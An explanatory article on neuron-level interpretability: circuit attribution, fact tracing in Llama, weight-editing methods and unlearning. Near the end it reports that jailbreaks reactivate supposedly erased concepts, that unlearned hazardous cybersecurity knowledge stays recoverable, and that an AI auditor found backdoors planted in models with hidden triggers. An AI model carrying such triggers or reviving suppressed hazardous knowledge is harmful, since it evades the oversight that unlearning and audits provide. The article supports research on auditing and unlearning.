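This leaves only sums, apart from one multiplication per neuron, of the gate factor by the up factor. That multiplication would count credit twice. If the gate factor is 3 and the up factor is 2, the product is 6. Each unit of the gate factor adds 2 to the product and each unit of the up factor adds 3, so each factor gets a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP therefore halves both credits, which brings the total back to 6. With this correction, the credits at each layer add up to the score they are supposed to explain.

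### Faithfulness and completeness

Attribution is only an estimate, so Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model. They took the neurons with the highest attribution as the circuit and ablated either everything outside it or the circuit itself, replacing activations with their averages over many sentences. Two scores summarise the results:

faithfulness = (circuit only − none) / (all − none)

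completeness = (all except the circuit − none) / (all − none)

Each term is the answer's score when only the named neurons work normally. Here is an invented example for "are" against "is":

| Neurons working normally | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 4.0 |
| Circuit only | 3.65 |
| All except the circuit | 1.2 |
| None | 0.5 |

The faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9, so the circuit alone reproduces 90% of what the neurons contribute. The completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, so 20% of the contribution remains without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so, confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.

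A circuit can do well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. Suppose a model had two identical sets of neurons, either of which could determine the verb on its own. Each set would have a faithfulness of 1. But removing either set would leave the model's output unchanged, so its completeness would also be 1, the worst possible result.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

The main test was subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a verb that matches its subject in number. It used four sentence patterns:

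| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| The parents | are |
| The athlete that the managers | like |
| The athlete that the managers like | does |
| The secretaries near the cars | have |

For each pattern, Arora and colleagues computed attributions from 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four patterns.

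Much of this success comes from using neurons as the units of a circuit rather than the numbers in a layer's output. When the team built circuits from the 4,096 numbers that each MLP adds to the residual stream, they needed about 100 times as many units to reach the same scores. A single neuron's effect is spread across all of those numbers. This may also help explain why Jamaa and colleagues, who used numbers of this kind as their units, found no special role for the units they selected.

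The team also compared neurons with features from the Llama Scope sparse autoencoders. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of features, but with RelP they were about the same size. Neurons have a practical advantage because they are part of the model, while a sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer's activity. The team let circuits include the leftover error as an extra component, although nobody knows what that error represents. Results were similar for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights.

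The 200 may be fewer than 200 different neurons, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token. In one of their circuits, neuron 12,056 in layer 19 appears three times, at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". The 200 come from about 2.75 million combinations of neuron and token in that sentence.

The other neurons also keep contributing their average activations. Averaging over many sentences removes most of the information about whether a particular subject is singular or plural, but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore has to supply only what differs between sentences. The team reports that neurons were still the most compact choice when it set these activations to zero instead.

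Attention stays active throughout, so a faithfulness of 1 means that these neurons reproduce what all the MLP neurons together contribute to the choice of verb. The 200 neurons could not determine the verb without attention, which carries information about the subject to the end of the sentence.

In a larger circuit of 500 components for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. The neurons at "cars", where the model has to produce the verb, are mostly in the last few layers and track the form of the verb. Transluce's automatic descriptions often miss these roles. For example, neuron 4,140 in layer 17 is described as responding to words for qualities or categories, but when Arora and colleagues read the passages that activate it most strongly, they found plural nouns in several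 languages.

### Why grammatical number is an easy case

Whether a subject is singular or plural is usually visible in the text, as in the "s" of "parents". The model only has to detect this, carry it forward to the verb and apply a rule that nearly every English sentence in its training text illustrates. There are only two possible answers, and the rule is the same whether the subject is "athletes", "managers" or "secretaries". A circuit that works for 300 sentences will therefore probably work for 40 new ones.

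The text "Martin Burrell works as a" doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to get "politician" from its weights. One person's job is almost no help in predicting anyone else's, so the model has to learn each link between a name and a job separately, even if those links share neurons.

Averaging attributions over 300 people would mostly remove neurons specific to one person from the ranking, because each would contribute to only one example. The resulting circuit would keep the neurons that help with occupations in general, so it could fail when tested on 40 new people even if each person's occupation depended on only a few neurons. Tracing knowledge about people therefore requires a separate circuit for each question, which is what Arora and colleagues used in their next experiment.

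### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question doesn't mention Texas, so if the model reasons in two steps, it has to identify Texas itself. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had used learned features to trace the same kind of question in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether single neurons in Llama would give similar results.

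1. They began the model's reply with "Answer:" and added up the logits of the five most likely next tokens.
2. For every neuron at every token, they computed its attribution to this total, with zero as the comparison, and kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of it.
3. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every dataset they examined and at many tokens, whatever the subject.
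4. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. From these, they chose 23 with especially meaningful Transluce descriptions and sorted them into six groups.
5. They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4, and checked whether the model's top answer changed.

| Group | Neurons | Layers (counting from 0) | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
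| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "state" in English; "state" in several languages; statehood |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | all mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un" |

Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' names. When the team suppressed the two Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. This is good evidence that the model works out the state on the way to the answer. If it had simply memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair, suppressing those neurons would be unlikely to produce another state's capital.

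The "state" group may have failed because the model doesn't need it to answer the question. The words "capital" and "Dallas" would probably be enough to produce "Austin". Other neurons might also have supplied the same information.

The group names make the circuit look tidier than it is. Neither of the Dallas neurons is specific to Dallas. One responds mainly to Houston and the other to places across Texas, so "Texan cities" would be a more accurate label. One of the neurons in the group that helps the model say "Austin" seems to respond to a sound or spelling. That group is tied to Austin only because it makes "Austin" more likely in this prompt.

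The selection also favoured a familiar result, because the six groups match the categories in the Anthropic study and the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions, leaving out the other 234. They also chose a steering factor for each group, and the group results come from this one question. A useful control would be to steer equally small groups drawn from the other 234 neurons. If steering many of those groups also made the model answer with other states' capitals, the hand-picked labels would explain less than they seem to.

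The score in step 1 can also credit neurons that don't help the model choose "Austin". A neuron that raised all five likely tokens equally would get credit for each of them, whereas in the grammar test a neuron got credit only for favouring one verb over the other. Some of the 257 neurons may therefore do general work, such as preparing the model to write a place name, which might also explain why the same 12 neurons kept appearing.

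#### One neuron across all 50 questions

Arora and colleagues ran the broader test on a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8,079 in layer 23, which is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 (silencing it) to 2 (doubling it) and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. For most of the 50 questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

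This is a large effect for one neuron. The model's wrong answer was the state, which is the result of the first step, as though the second step had failed. The neuron seems to help the model get from any state to its capital. In that respect, it is more like Liu and colleagues' relation neurons than like an entity cell, and someone searching for neurons about Texas or Austin could easily overlook it.

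### A label that mentions US presidents

Attribution can also correct a neuron's automatic description. Arora and colleagues traced the chat model's answers to 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that mattered for a particular last digit. For each digit, they found at least one neuron whose attribution ranked sums ending in that digit above the others, or below them, at least 90% of the time. The best neuron for the digit 1 did so 99.9% of the time, yet its automatic description mentions the word "and" before lists and not arithmetic.

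The clearest example is neuron 10,436 in layer 28, whose attribution is closely associated with sums ending in 7. Its description is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents or historical timelines. In both years, the marked token is the first three digits, so the neuron is active just before a 7.

Presidents took office in 1797 and 2017, so the neuron could activate on texts about presidents even if it responded only to an upcoming 7. A search of the descriptions for "presidents" would find this neuron, and the passages that activate it most strongly might well be about presidents. It could also affect answers to questions about presidents when the answer was a year ending in 7. Liu and colleagues tested presidents only with questions about years, so a neuron like this could have affected their results without representing anything about presidents.

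### Several paths to the same fact

A few hundred neurons can have high attribution for a fact without the model needing all of them or storing the fact in them. In the same November 2026 study that described the "John" neuron, Shone and Dunlap examined how models recall facts. They found that several paths usually contribute to an answer, and that researchers generally have to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong. The neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

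An invented example shows how this could work. A model has to complete "Barack Obama's wife is called", and three groups of neurons raise the scores of possible names:

| Group of neurons | Michelle | Malia | Hillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People close to Obama | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| First ladies | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Women's first names | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Silencing any one group leaves "Michelle" ahead. Silencing both the first and second groups leaves all three names tied at a score of 2. Each group has a recognisable subject related to the fact, but none stores "Obama's wife is Michelle" by itself, and the answer comes from adding the groups' contributions together.

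The example also shows why different tests can disagree. Silencing any one group would leave the answer unchanged, which would suggest that none of them is necessary. Attribution to the score of "Michelle" would count all three groups as contributing, including the group for women's names, which doesn't help the model choose between the candidates. A search for neurons associated with presidents' families would find the first-ladies group, even though silencing it alone would not change the answer.

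Earlier results from Llama are consistent with this. The model still recalled most of the facts that Liu and colleagues examined for cumulative effects until they silenced two groups of neurons together. In Llama-3.1-8B, forcing the activations of an entity's top neurons seldom restored recall.

When a model has several paths to an answer, breaking the answer by silencing some neurons doesn't show that the fact is stored in them. Attribution can also miss a backup neuron that activates only when others are silenced, because its activation, and therefore its attribution, would be zero on a normal run. Measuring completeness can reveal such a backup, since the answer would survive when the circuit is removed.

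When several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well, there may be no way to say which one is correct. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as one reason interpretability research is prone to false discoveries and its findings often fail to carry over to new cases.

Shone and Dunlap conclude, more optimistically, that facts are distributed but still readable. But the evidence that the neurons are "related" to a fact needs a baseline, because people easily see connections. Neurons for politics, Chicago, marriage and women's names could all seem relevant to Obama's wife. One could mix these neurons with ones traced from other facts and check whether a judge who didn't know their origin could match each neuron to its fact.

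### What a circuit leaves out

Attention is the largest omission from the neuron circuits. It brings information from "Dallas" and "capital" to the last token, and the circuits leave it running without explaining it. RelP also treats the attention pattern as fixed when it assigns credit, so a neuron that mainly changes which earlier words the model draws on gets no credit for that effect.

Arora and colleagues separately tested RelP on a benchmark where the components are whole attention heads and MLP layers. Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between tokens. The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so zero is perfect. In Llama 3.1, RelP scored 0.00 on arithmetic and 0.01 on choosing which of two names completes a sentence, compared with about 0.75 for a random ranking of components. It scored 0.15 on two sets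 of school science questions. Even with attention included, the circuits reproduced the model's behavior better on the narrow tasks than on the questions that require knowledge.

A list of neurons also doesn't show how they are connected. When Arora and colleagues traced the links among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built a system that groups and describes the neurons automatically.

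The rest of the prompt is mostly constant in these tests, since all the capital questions have the same form, come with an empty system prompt and end with "Answer:". The neurons that prepare the model to write a short English answer do similar work each time, and neither the hand-picked groups nor the steering tests explain them. A circuit for "Austin" might include some different neurons if the same question came up halfway through a conversation in Spanish.

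Each circuit also explains only one next token. "Austin" is a single token, but a paragraph about Austin might have 100, each with its own circuit. Once the model has written "Austin is the capital of", the answer is in the text, and the model can copy it when producing later tokens instead of recalling it. Adding up the circuits for a long answer would therefore combine different kinds of computation, such as recall and copying, and the most important choice may have come many tokens before the one being explained.

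Ordinary text requires far more neurons than these questions do, at least 14,000 per token in inneratom-ai's tests on other models. That figure and the figure of 200 measure different things. The grammar test compares only two verbs in sentences with a known pattern, and it gives all the other neurons their average activations. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. A small circuit can account for one choice even though the model needs a large share of its neurons to produce the text around it.

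Two major research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025) describes their team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce, while methods that translate internal activity into text are making better progress. The Anthropic team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Llama does this on a small scale when it gets from Dallas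 to Austin without mentioning Texas.

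## Does changing the located weights change what the model knows?

Ablation and injection last for only one run of the model, but researchers can also change the weights permanently. For a single neuron, a permanent edit can be equivalent to ablation, since replacing the neuron's output vector with zeros has the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every token of every text. But researchers who ablate a neuron choose the prompts, and often the tokens too, whereas an edited model has to work on any prompt it is given.

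Suppose someone edits Llama so that it completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Cork". Several further tests would show whether more than that one sentence has changed:

| Test | Example | Result if the edit changed the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "The Irish government sits in" | Cork |
| Implied fact | "The river that runs through Ireland's capital is the" | Lee |
| Reversal | "Cork is the capital of" | Ireland |
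| Neighbouring fact | "The capital of Portugal is" | Lisbon, as before |
| Further training | Train the model on Irish history, then ask again | Cork |

Similar tests apply when the aim is to delete a fact. Further training is especially useful for this, because if a deleted fact returns after training on text that doesn't contain it, some trace of it must have remained in the weights.

### Rewriting one fact

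*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the best-known editing method. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, the down projection W, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. It treats W as a lookup table. The key k is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the layer's output, Wk.

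To change a fact, one first searches for a value v* that would make the model give the new answer. One then makes the smallest change to W that turns k into v*, where "smallest" means disturbing the layer's output on ordinary text as little as possible:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C records which neurons tend to be active together in a large sample of text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on common patterns of activation. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers times a row of numbers.

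For example, a layer might have two neurons with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first number in the layer's output favours "Dublin" when positive and "Cork" when negative. On "Ireland" both activations are 1, so the layer outputs (1, 1). To change this to (−1, 1), the edit has to add (−2, 0). If C has no effect, the formula splits this equally between the neurons and adds (−1, 0) to each output vector, which gives (0, 0) and (−1, 1).

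| Activations for the name | Layer wrote | Layer writes after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), Ireland | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, −1), an unrelated name | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0), a partly similar name | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The edit works for Ireland and doesn't affect the result for the unrelated name, but it damages the result for the name whose activations overlap with Ireland's. It also makes the second neuron push towards "Cork", although that neuron had no connection with either city before.

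In Llama-3.1-8B the down projection of one layer has 58.7 million weights, or 0.7% of the model, and an edit of this kind can change all of them. Every output vector in the layer moves in the same direction, by an amount that depends mostly on how active its neuron is on the subject's name. ROME therefore needs to locate a layer and a token, but not a group of neurons. MEMIT, which Meng and several of the same colleagues published in 2023, extends the idea to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. If K holds the keys of the new facts, R holds the differences between the desired values and the current ones, and C is scaled to set how strongly the edit protects existing behaviour, the update for one layer is

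W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

### Where a fact appears to be, and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original vector at one layer and one token at a time to see where the answer came back. The effect was strongest in the middle MLP layers of GPT models, at the last token of the name.

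Hase and colleagues tested whether this procedure finds the best place to edit in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which appeared a month before Meta released the first Llama. They could change a fact by editing weights in a different place from where tracing located it. The tracing results did not show which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing an old fact with a new one. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one of these, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

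Tracing may locate a fact correctly even if an edit to a different layer changes the model's output. All layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in layer 15 can outweigh what layer 6 has written without changing layer 6. For the same reason, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited weights contained the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether successful edits are evidence of where a fact is stored.

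Nobody knows where a naturally trained model stores a given fact, so researchers can't check whether a location method has found the right weights. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a testbed, built on OLMo models, that fixes the storage location before the model sees the information. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method, which is meant to make a model forget something, changes the right weights. The paper cites Lee and colleagues (2025) as finding that success in unlearning, as in editing, did not depend on targeting the weights that location methods had selected. Information planted in chosen weights may behave differently from facts that a model learned in ordinary training.

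### Word patterns or knowledge?

Niu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). The Knowledge Neuron Thesis, which grew out of Dai and colleagues' work on BERT, is that MLP weights store facts such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa". Niu and colleagues argue that the weights store patterns of words, and that a successful edit changes a pattern without changing what people ordinarily call knowledge. They used the same editing methods to alter grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun. They also found that edited facts carried over poorly to reversed sentences and synonyms.

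The grammar result is the weaker part of this argument. A model's grammar must also be stored in its weights, and the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for plural nouns show that part of it is in the MLP layers. An edit can change both grammar and facts without this showing that either is absent. The failure to carry over is more serious, because someone who believes that Ireland's capital is Cork can also say which country has Cork as its capital.

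Later experiments on Llama meet some of these demands, with questions in both directions, in other languages and in open-ended form. However, they delete concepts, which is easier than rewriting facts. After a deletion, the model only has to stop answering correctly about the subject, while after a rewrite it has to give new answers that are consistent with one another, including the one about the river.

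### Reversing one to four vectors

The smallest of these edits comes from Davies, Iacovides and Mandic (2024), in *Targeted Angular Reversal of Weights (TARS) for Knowledge Removal*. This was the work that led to Davies's study of the "dog" and "California" neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B, TARS works as follows:

1. Give the model a long description of the concept, ending in a phrase such as "This is a description of", so that the concept's name should come next. The residual stream at the last token, after the final layer, serves as a rough vector for the concept.
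2. Add random noise to this vector many times, keep the versions that still give the concept's word a probability of at least 95%, and average them. For "Sherlock", the team generated over 11 million versions.
3. Compare the result with all 917,504 gate and up vectors in the model.
4. Replace the most similar ones with the concept vector, rescaled and pointing the opposite way.

Each replaced vector has 4,096 weights, or 0.00005% of the model.

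| Concept | Vectors replaced | Probability of its name before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | 1 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Saturn | 4 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Voldemort | 3 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Davies and colleagues also started from the names. The edited model continued "Sherlock Holmes is" with "a high quality game" or attributed the stories to an invented author, and it described Saturn as the largest planet. Removing "dog" took one replacement and worked in languages the team had not targeted. The probabilities of "chien" after a French description and "Hund" after a German one also fell to 0.00. The model still produced animals in French, where the completions became "félin" (a member of the cat family) and "loup" (wolf).

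The side effects on other text were small. After removing five concepts from the same model, the team compared its next-token probabilities with the original model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The median divergence was 0.0015 on general Wikipedia text, compared with 0.09 on the article about dogs and 0.89 on the one about Sherlock Holmes.

Llama is very unlikely to store its knowledge of Sherlock Holmes in one vector, since Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually reach the answer by several paths. The reversal suggests a simpler explanation. If the replaced vector is a neuron's gate vector, the gate nearly closes whenever the concept appears, and the neuron's activation stays close to zero. If it is an up vector and the gate is open, the activation changes sign and can become large, so the neuron suppresses what it used to promote. This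 can make a word much less likely even if other neurons still supply the information, much as multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 did in Qwen. It could also produce odd descriptions whenever "Sherlock" appears in the prompt.

Setting the same vector to zero would help separate the two cases. If the probability of "Sherlock" stayed near 0.41, then editing the vector can suppress the concept, but the model doesn't depend on the vector. Retraining the edited model on detective fiction without Holmes would show how much of its knowledge of Holmes the edit had removed. The TARS experiments include neither test.

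### Single vectors for concepts in Llama 2

The benchmark ConceptVectors starts from neurons' output vectors instead. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched all 352,256 of these vectors in the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They used a simple score to discard 30% of the vectors in each layer. GPT-4 then rated how clearly the 200 words each remaining vector promotes most expressed one concept, and the researchers reviewed the best candidates by hand. The vector for Harry Potter promotes pieces of words such as "Hog", "Herm" and "Vol", along with "wand" and "magic".

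The search produced 130 candidate vectors. The team tested each one by adding random noise to it, then asking the model ten questions about the concept linked to that vector and questions about five other concepts. They kept a vector only if the answers about its concept changed substantially and the answers about the others stayed similar. This left 105 vectors, all in layers 12 to 27. So changing the 4,096 weights in one vector, about 0.00006% of the model, can disrupt answers about one concept and leave answers about others mostly intact.

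The noise makes this evidence less direct than it seems. It has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 numbers, so its length is about 6.4. Whenever the neuron is active, it writes that random vector, scaled by its activation, into the residual stream. A neuron that was active only on Harry Potter would therefore disrupt answers about Harry Potter even if its original output contributed nothing to them. The test shows that the neuron is active on the right texts and that the model is sensitive to what it writes there. As with TARS, replacing the vector with zeros would better test whether the model depends on the original vector.

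Hong and colleagues regard changing a concept's vector as a minimum requirement for any method meant to erase the concept, but they don't suggest that one vector holds everything about it. They chose concepts with clear, effective vectors, so their 105 successes among 352,256 neurons don't measure how common such vectors are.

The usual unlearning methods in the benchmark do badly by this minimum standard. Gradient ascent, for example, trains a model to make text about the concept less likely. After this training, the concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with their original versions and promoted almost the same words, but the model's answers had changed a great deal. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, answers about the concept scored 0.35 against the model's earlier ones. Answers about unrelated concepts scored 0.38, so the method had damaged them almost as much.

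Hong and colleagues conclude that such methods suppress knowledge rather than erase it. An unchanged output vector isn't enough to prove this, because training might have altered the gate so that the neuron no longer responds, or cut off other parts of the recall process. But Hong and colleagues also found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, made the concept vectors more active again, and that ablating the vectors directly made the jailbreaks less successful.

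### Removing a concept from many output vectors

If a neuron's output vector mixes several concepts, deleting the whole vector removes the others along with the target. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to remove only the target concept's part. Their method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP layer's outputs. Since a layer's output is a sum of its neurons' output vectors, they reasoned that the autoencoder can also split each vector into features.

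The researchers looked for features that promote or suppress words related to the concept, and inspected them by hand. For Greek culture, they kept a feature that promoted "Greek", "Greece" and "grecque" but rejected one that also promoted "Italians" and "Egyptians". They then found the output vectors in which a chosen feature was strong, changed its strength, and put the rebuilt vectors back into the model. The number of vectors edited depended on a cut-off, which they tuned separately for each concept. They avoided editing every vector because each reconstruction adds a small error.

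A negative activation reverses the effect of a neuron's output vector, as with the "John" neuron. So before editing, the team ran text about the concept through the model and recorded whether each neuron's activation was usually positive or negative.

They compared PISCES with four other methods on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf, baseball and uranium. Two of these methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, edit facts directly in the weights. ELM trains a small set of added weights, and RMU trains the model to scramble its internal vectors on text about the concept. The results below are for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and are given as percentages of the unedited model's accuracy.

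| Method | Questions on the concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge test | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |

Even with PISCES, the model loses about an eighth of its accuracy on closely related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target is Harry Potter. This loss hardly shows up on the general knowledge test, so accuracy on related subjects is the more demanding test of whether a set of weights belongs to one concept.

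Before retraining, PISCES and RMU are indistinguishable within the margins of error, but they differ in the last column, which shows the results after retraining. The team trained each edited model on text about the concept after filtering out sentences that might contain answers to the test questions. Models edited with RMU, ELM, MEMIT and AlphaEdit regained nearly all the accuracy they had lost, while those edited with PISCES regained about 62%. The retraining text could hardly have supplied the answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived even the PISCES edit, though the filter may have missed related information that made some questions answerable.

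The difference between 65% and 93% is the best evidence in Llama that editing weights selected for a concept helps. It doesn't show that selecting a location is enough, because MEMIT also edits chosen layers and lost all its effect. PISCES also reverses a feature instead of only removing it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the feature's strength to between −4 and −50 times its highest value in any of the layer's output vectors, so the edited neurons write against the concept. The strength of that opposing signal may explain part of the resistance to retraining. Setting the features to exactly zero and retraining again would show how much.

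Feature quality also mattered. In Gemma 2 2B, the other model in the study, concepts with clear and well-matched features, such as golf and the Republic of Ireland, were the easiest to erase, while uranium was difficult. When erasing a concept required editing more features, the model tended to lose more general knowledge. PISCES does not edit attention heads, which the team says may also store some knowledge.

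### Forgotten or hidden?

In their second study of November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested public models that others had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. They found that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. The test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter, which is the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. Training can impair a model's ability to choose a letter much more than its ability to recognise the answer.

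*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) summarises a controlled Microsoft study in which researchers altered the questions and used strategic prompts, and could then draw out information that standard tests suggested a model had forgotten. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes experiments on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned by a different method, testing whether researchers can reliably tell suppressed knowledge from deleted knowledge.

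Knowledge is hard to delete when a model can reach the answer by many routes. According to 凤凰网, the companion study removed 15 of 18 test facts, and each removal required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that helped the model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. The model had lost the specific answer but kept much of the related information. Similarly, after TARS was applied to Llama, the model gave wolves and lions in place of dogs.

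### Old neurons in retrained models

Training that adds a behaviour also seems to reuse functions that neurons acquired in the original training. Shone and Dunlap found this reuse when they compared each neuron in the original models with the same neuron in models deliberately retrained to show unusual behaviours. One example was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular cue.

This makes neurons useful for finding out what a model has learned. In a blind test that 凤凰网 describes, Claude Opus 5.5 examined 58 small sets of added weights, each of which gave a model a hidden behaviour. It audited each one three times with each of three toolsets. It identified the behaviour correctly in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's output, in 61% when it could also push the model along the directions that retraining had changed most, and in 75% when it had readings from the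 neurons as well. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The auditor's prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but with the neuron readings the auditor identified it all three times. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using descriptions of what each model had learned.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons' output vectors as steering vectors in open-weight models. The vectors worked about as well as trained methods and needed no extra training or labelled examples. Trained classifiers are usually still better at detecting harmful text, probably because they can combine evidence from many directions, while a neuron chosen for one subject responds only to the part of that subject that its gate and up vectors pick out.
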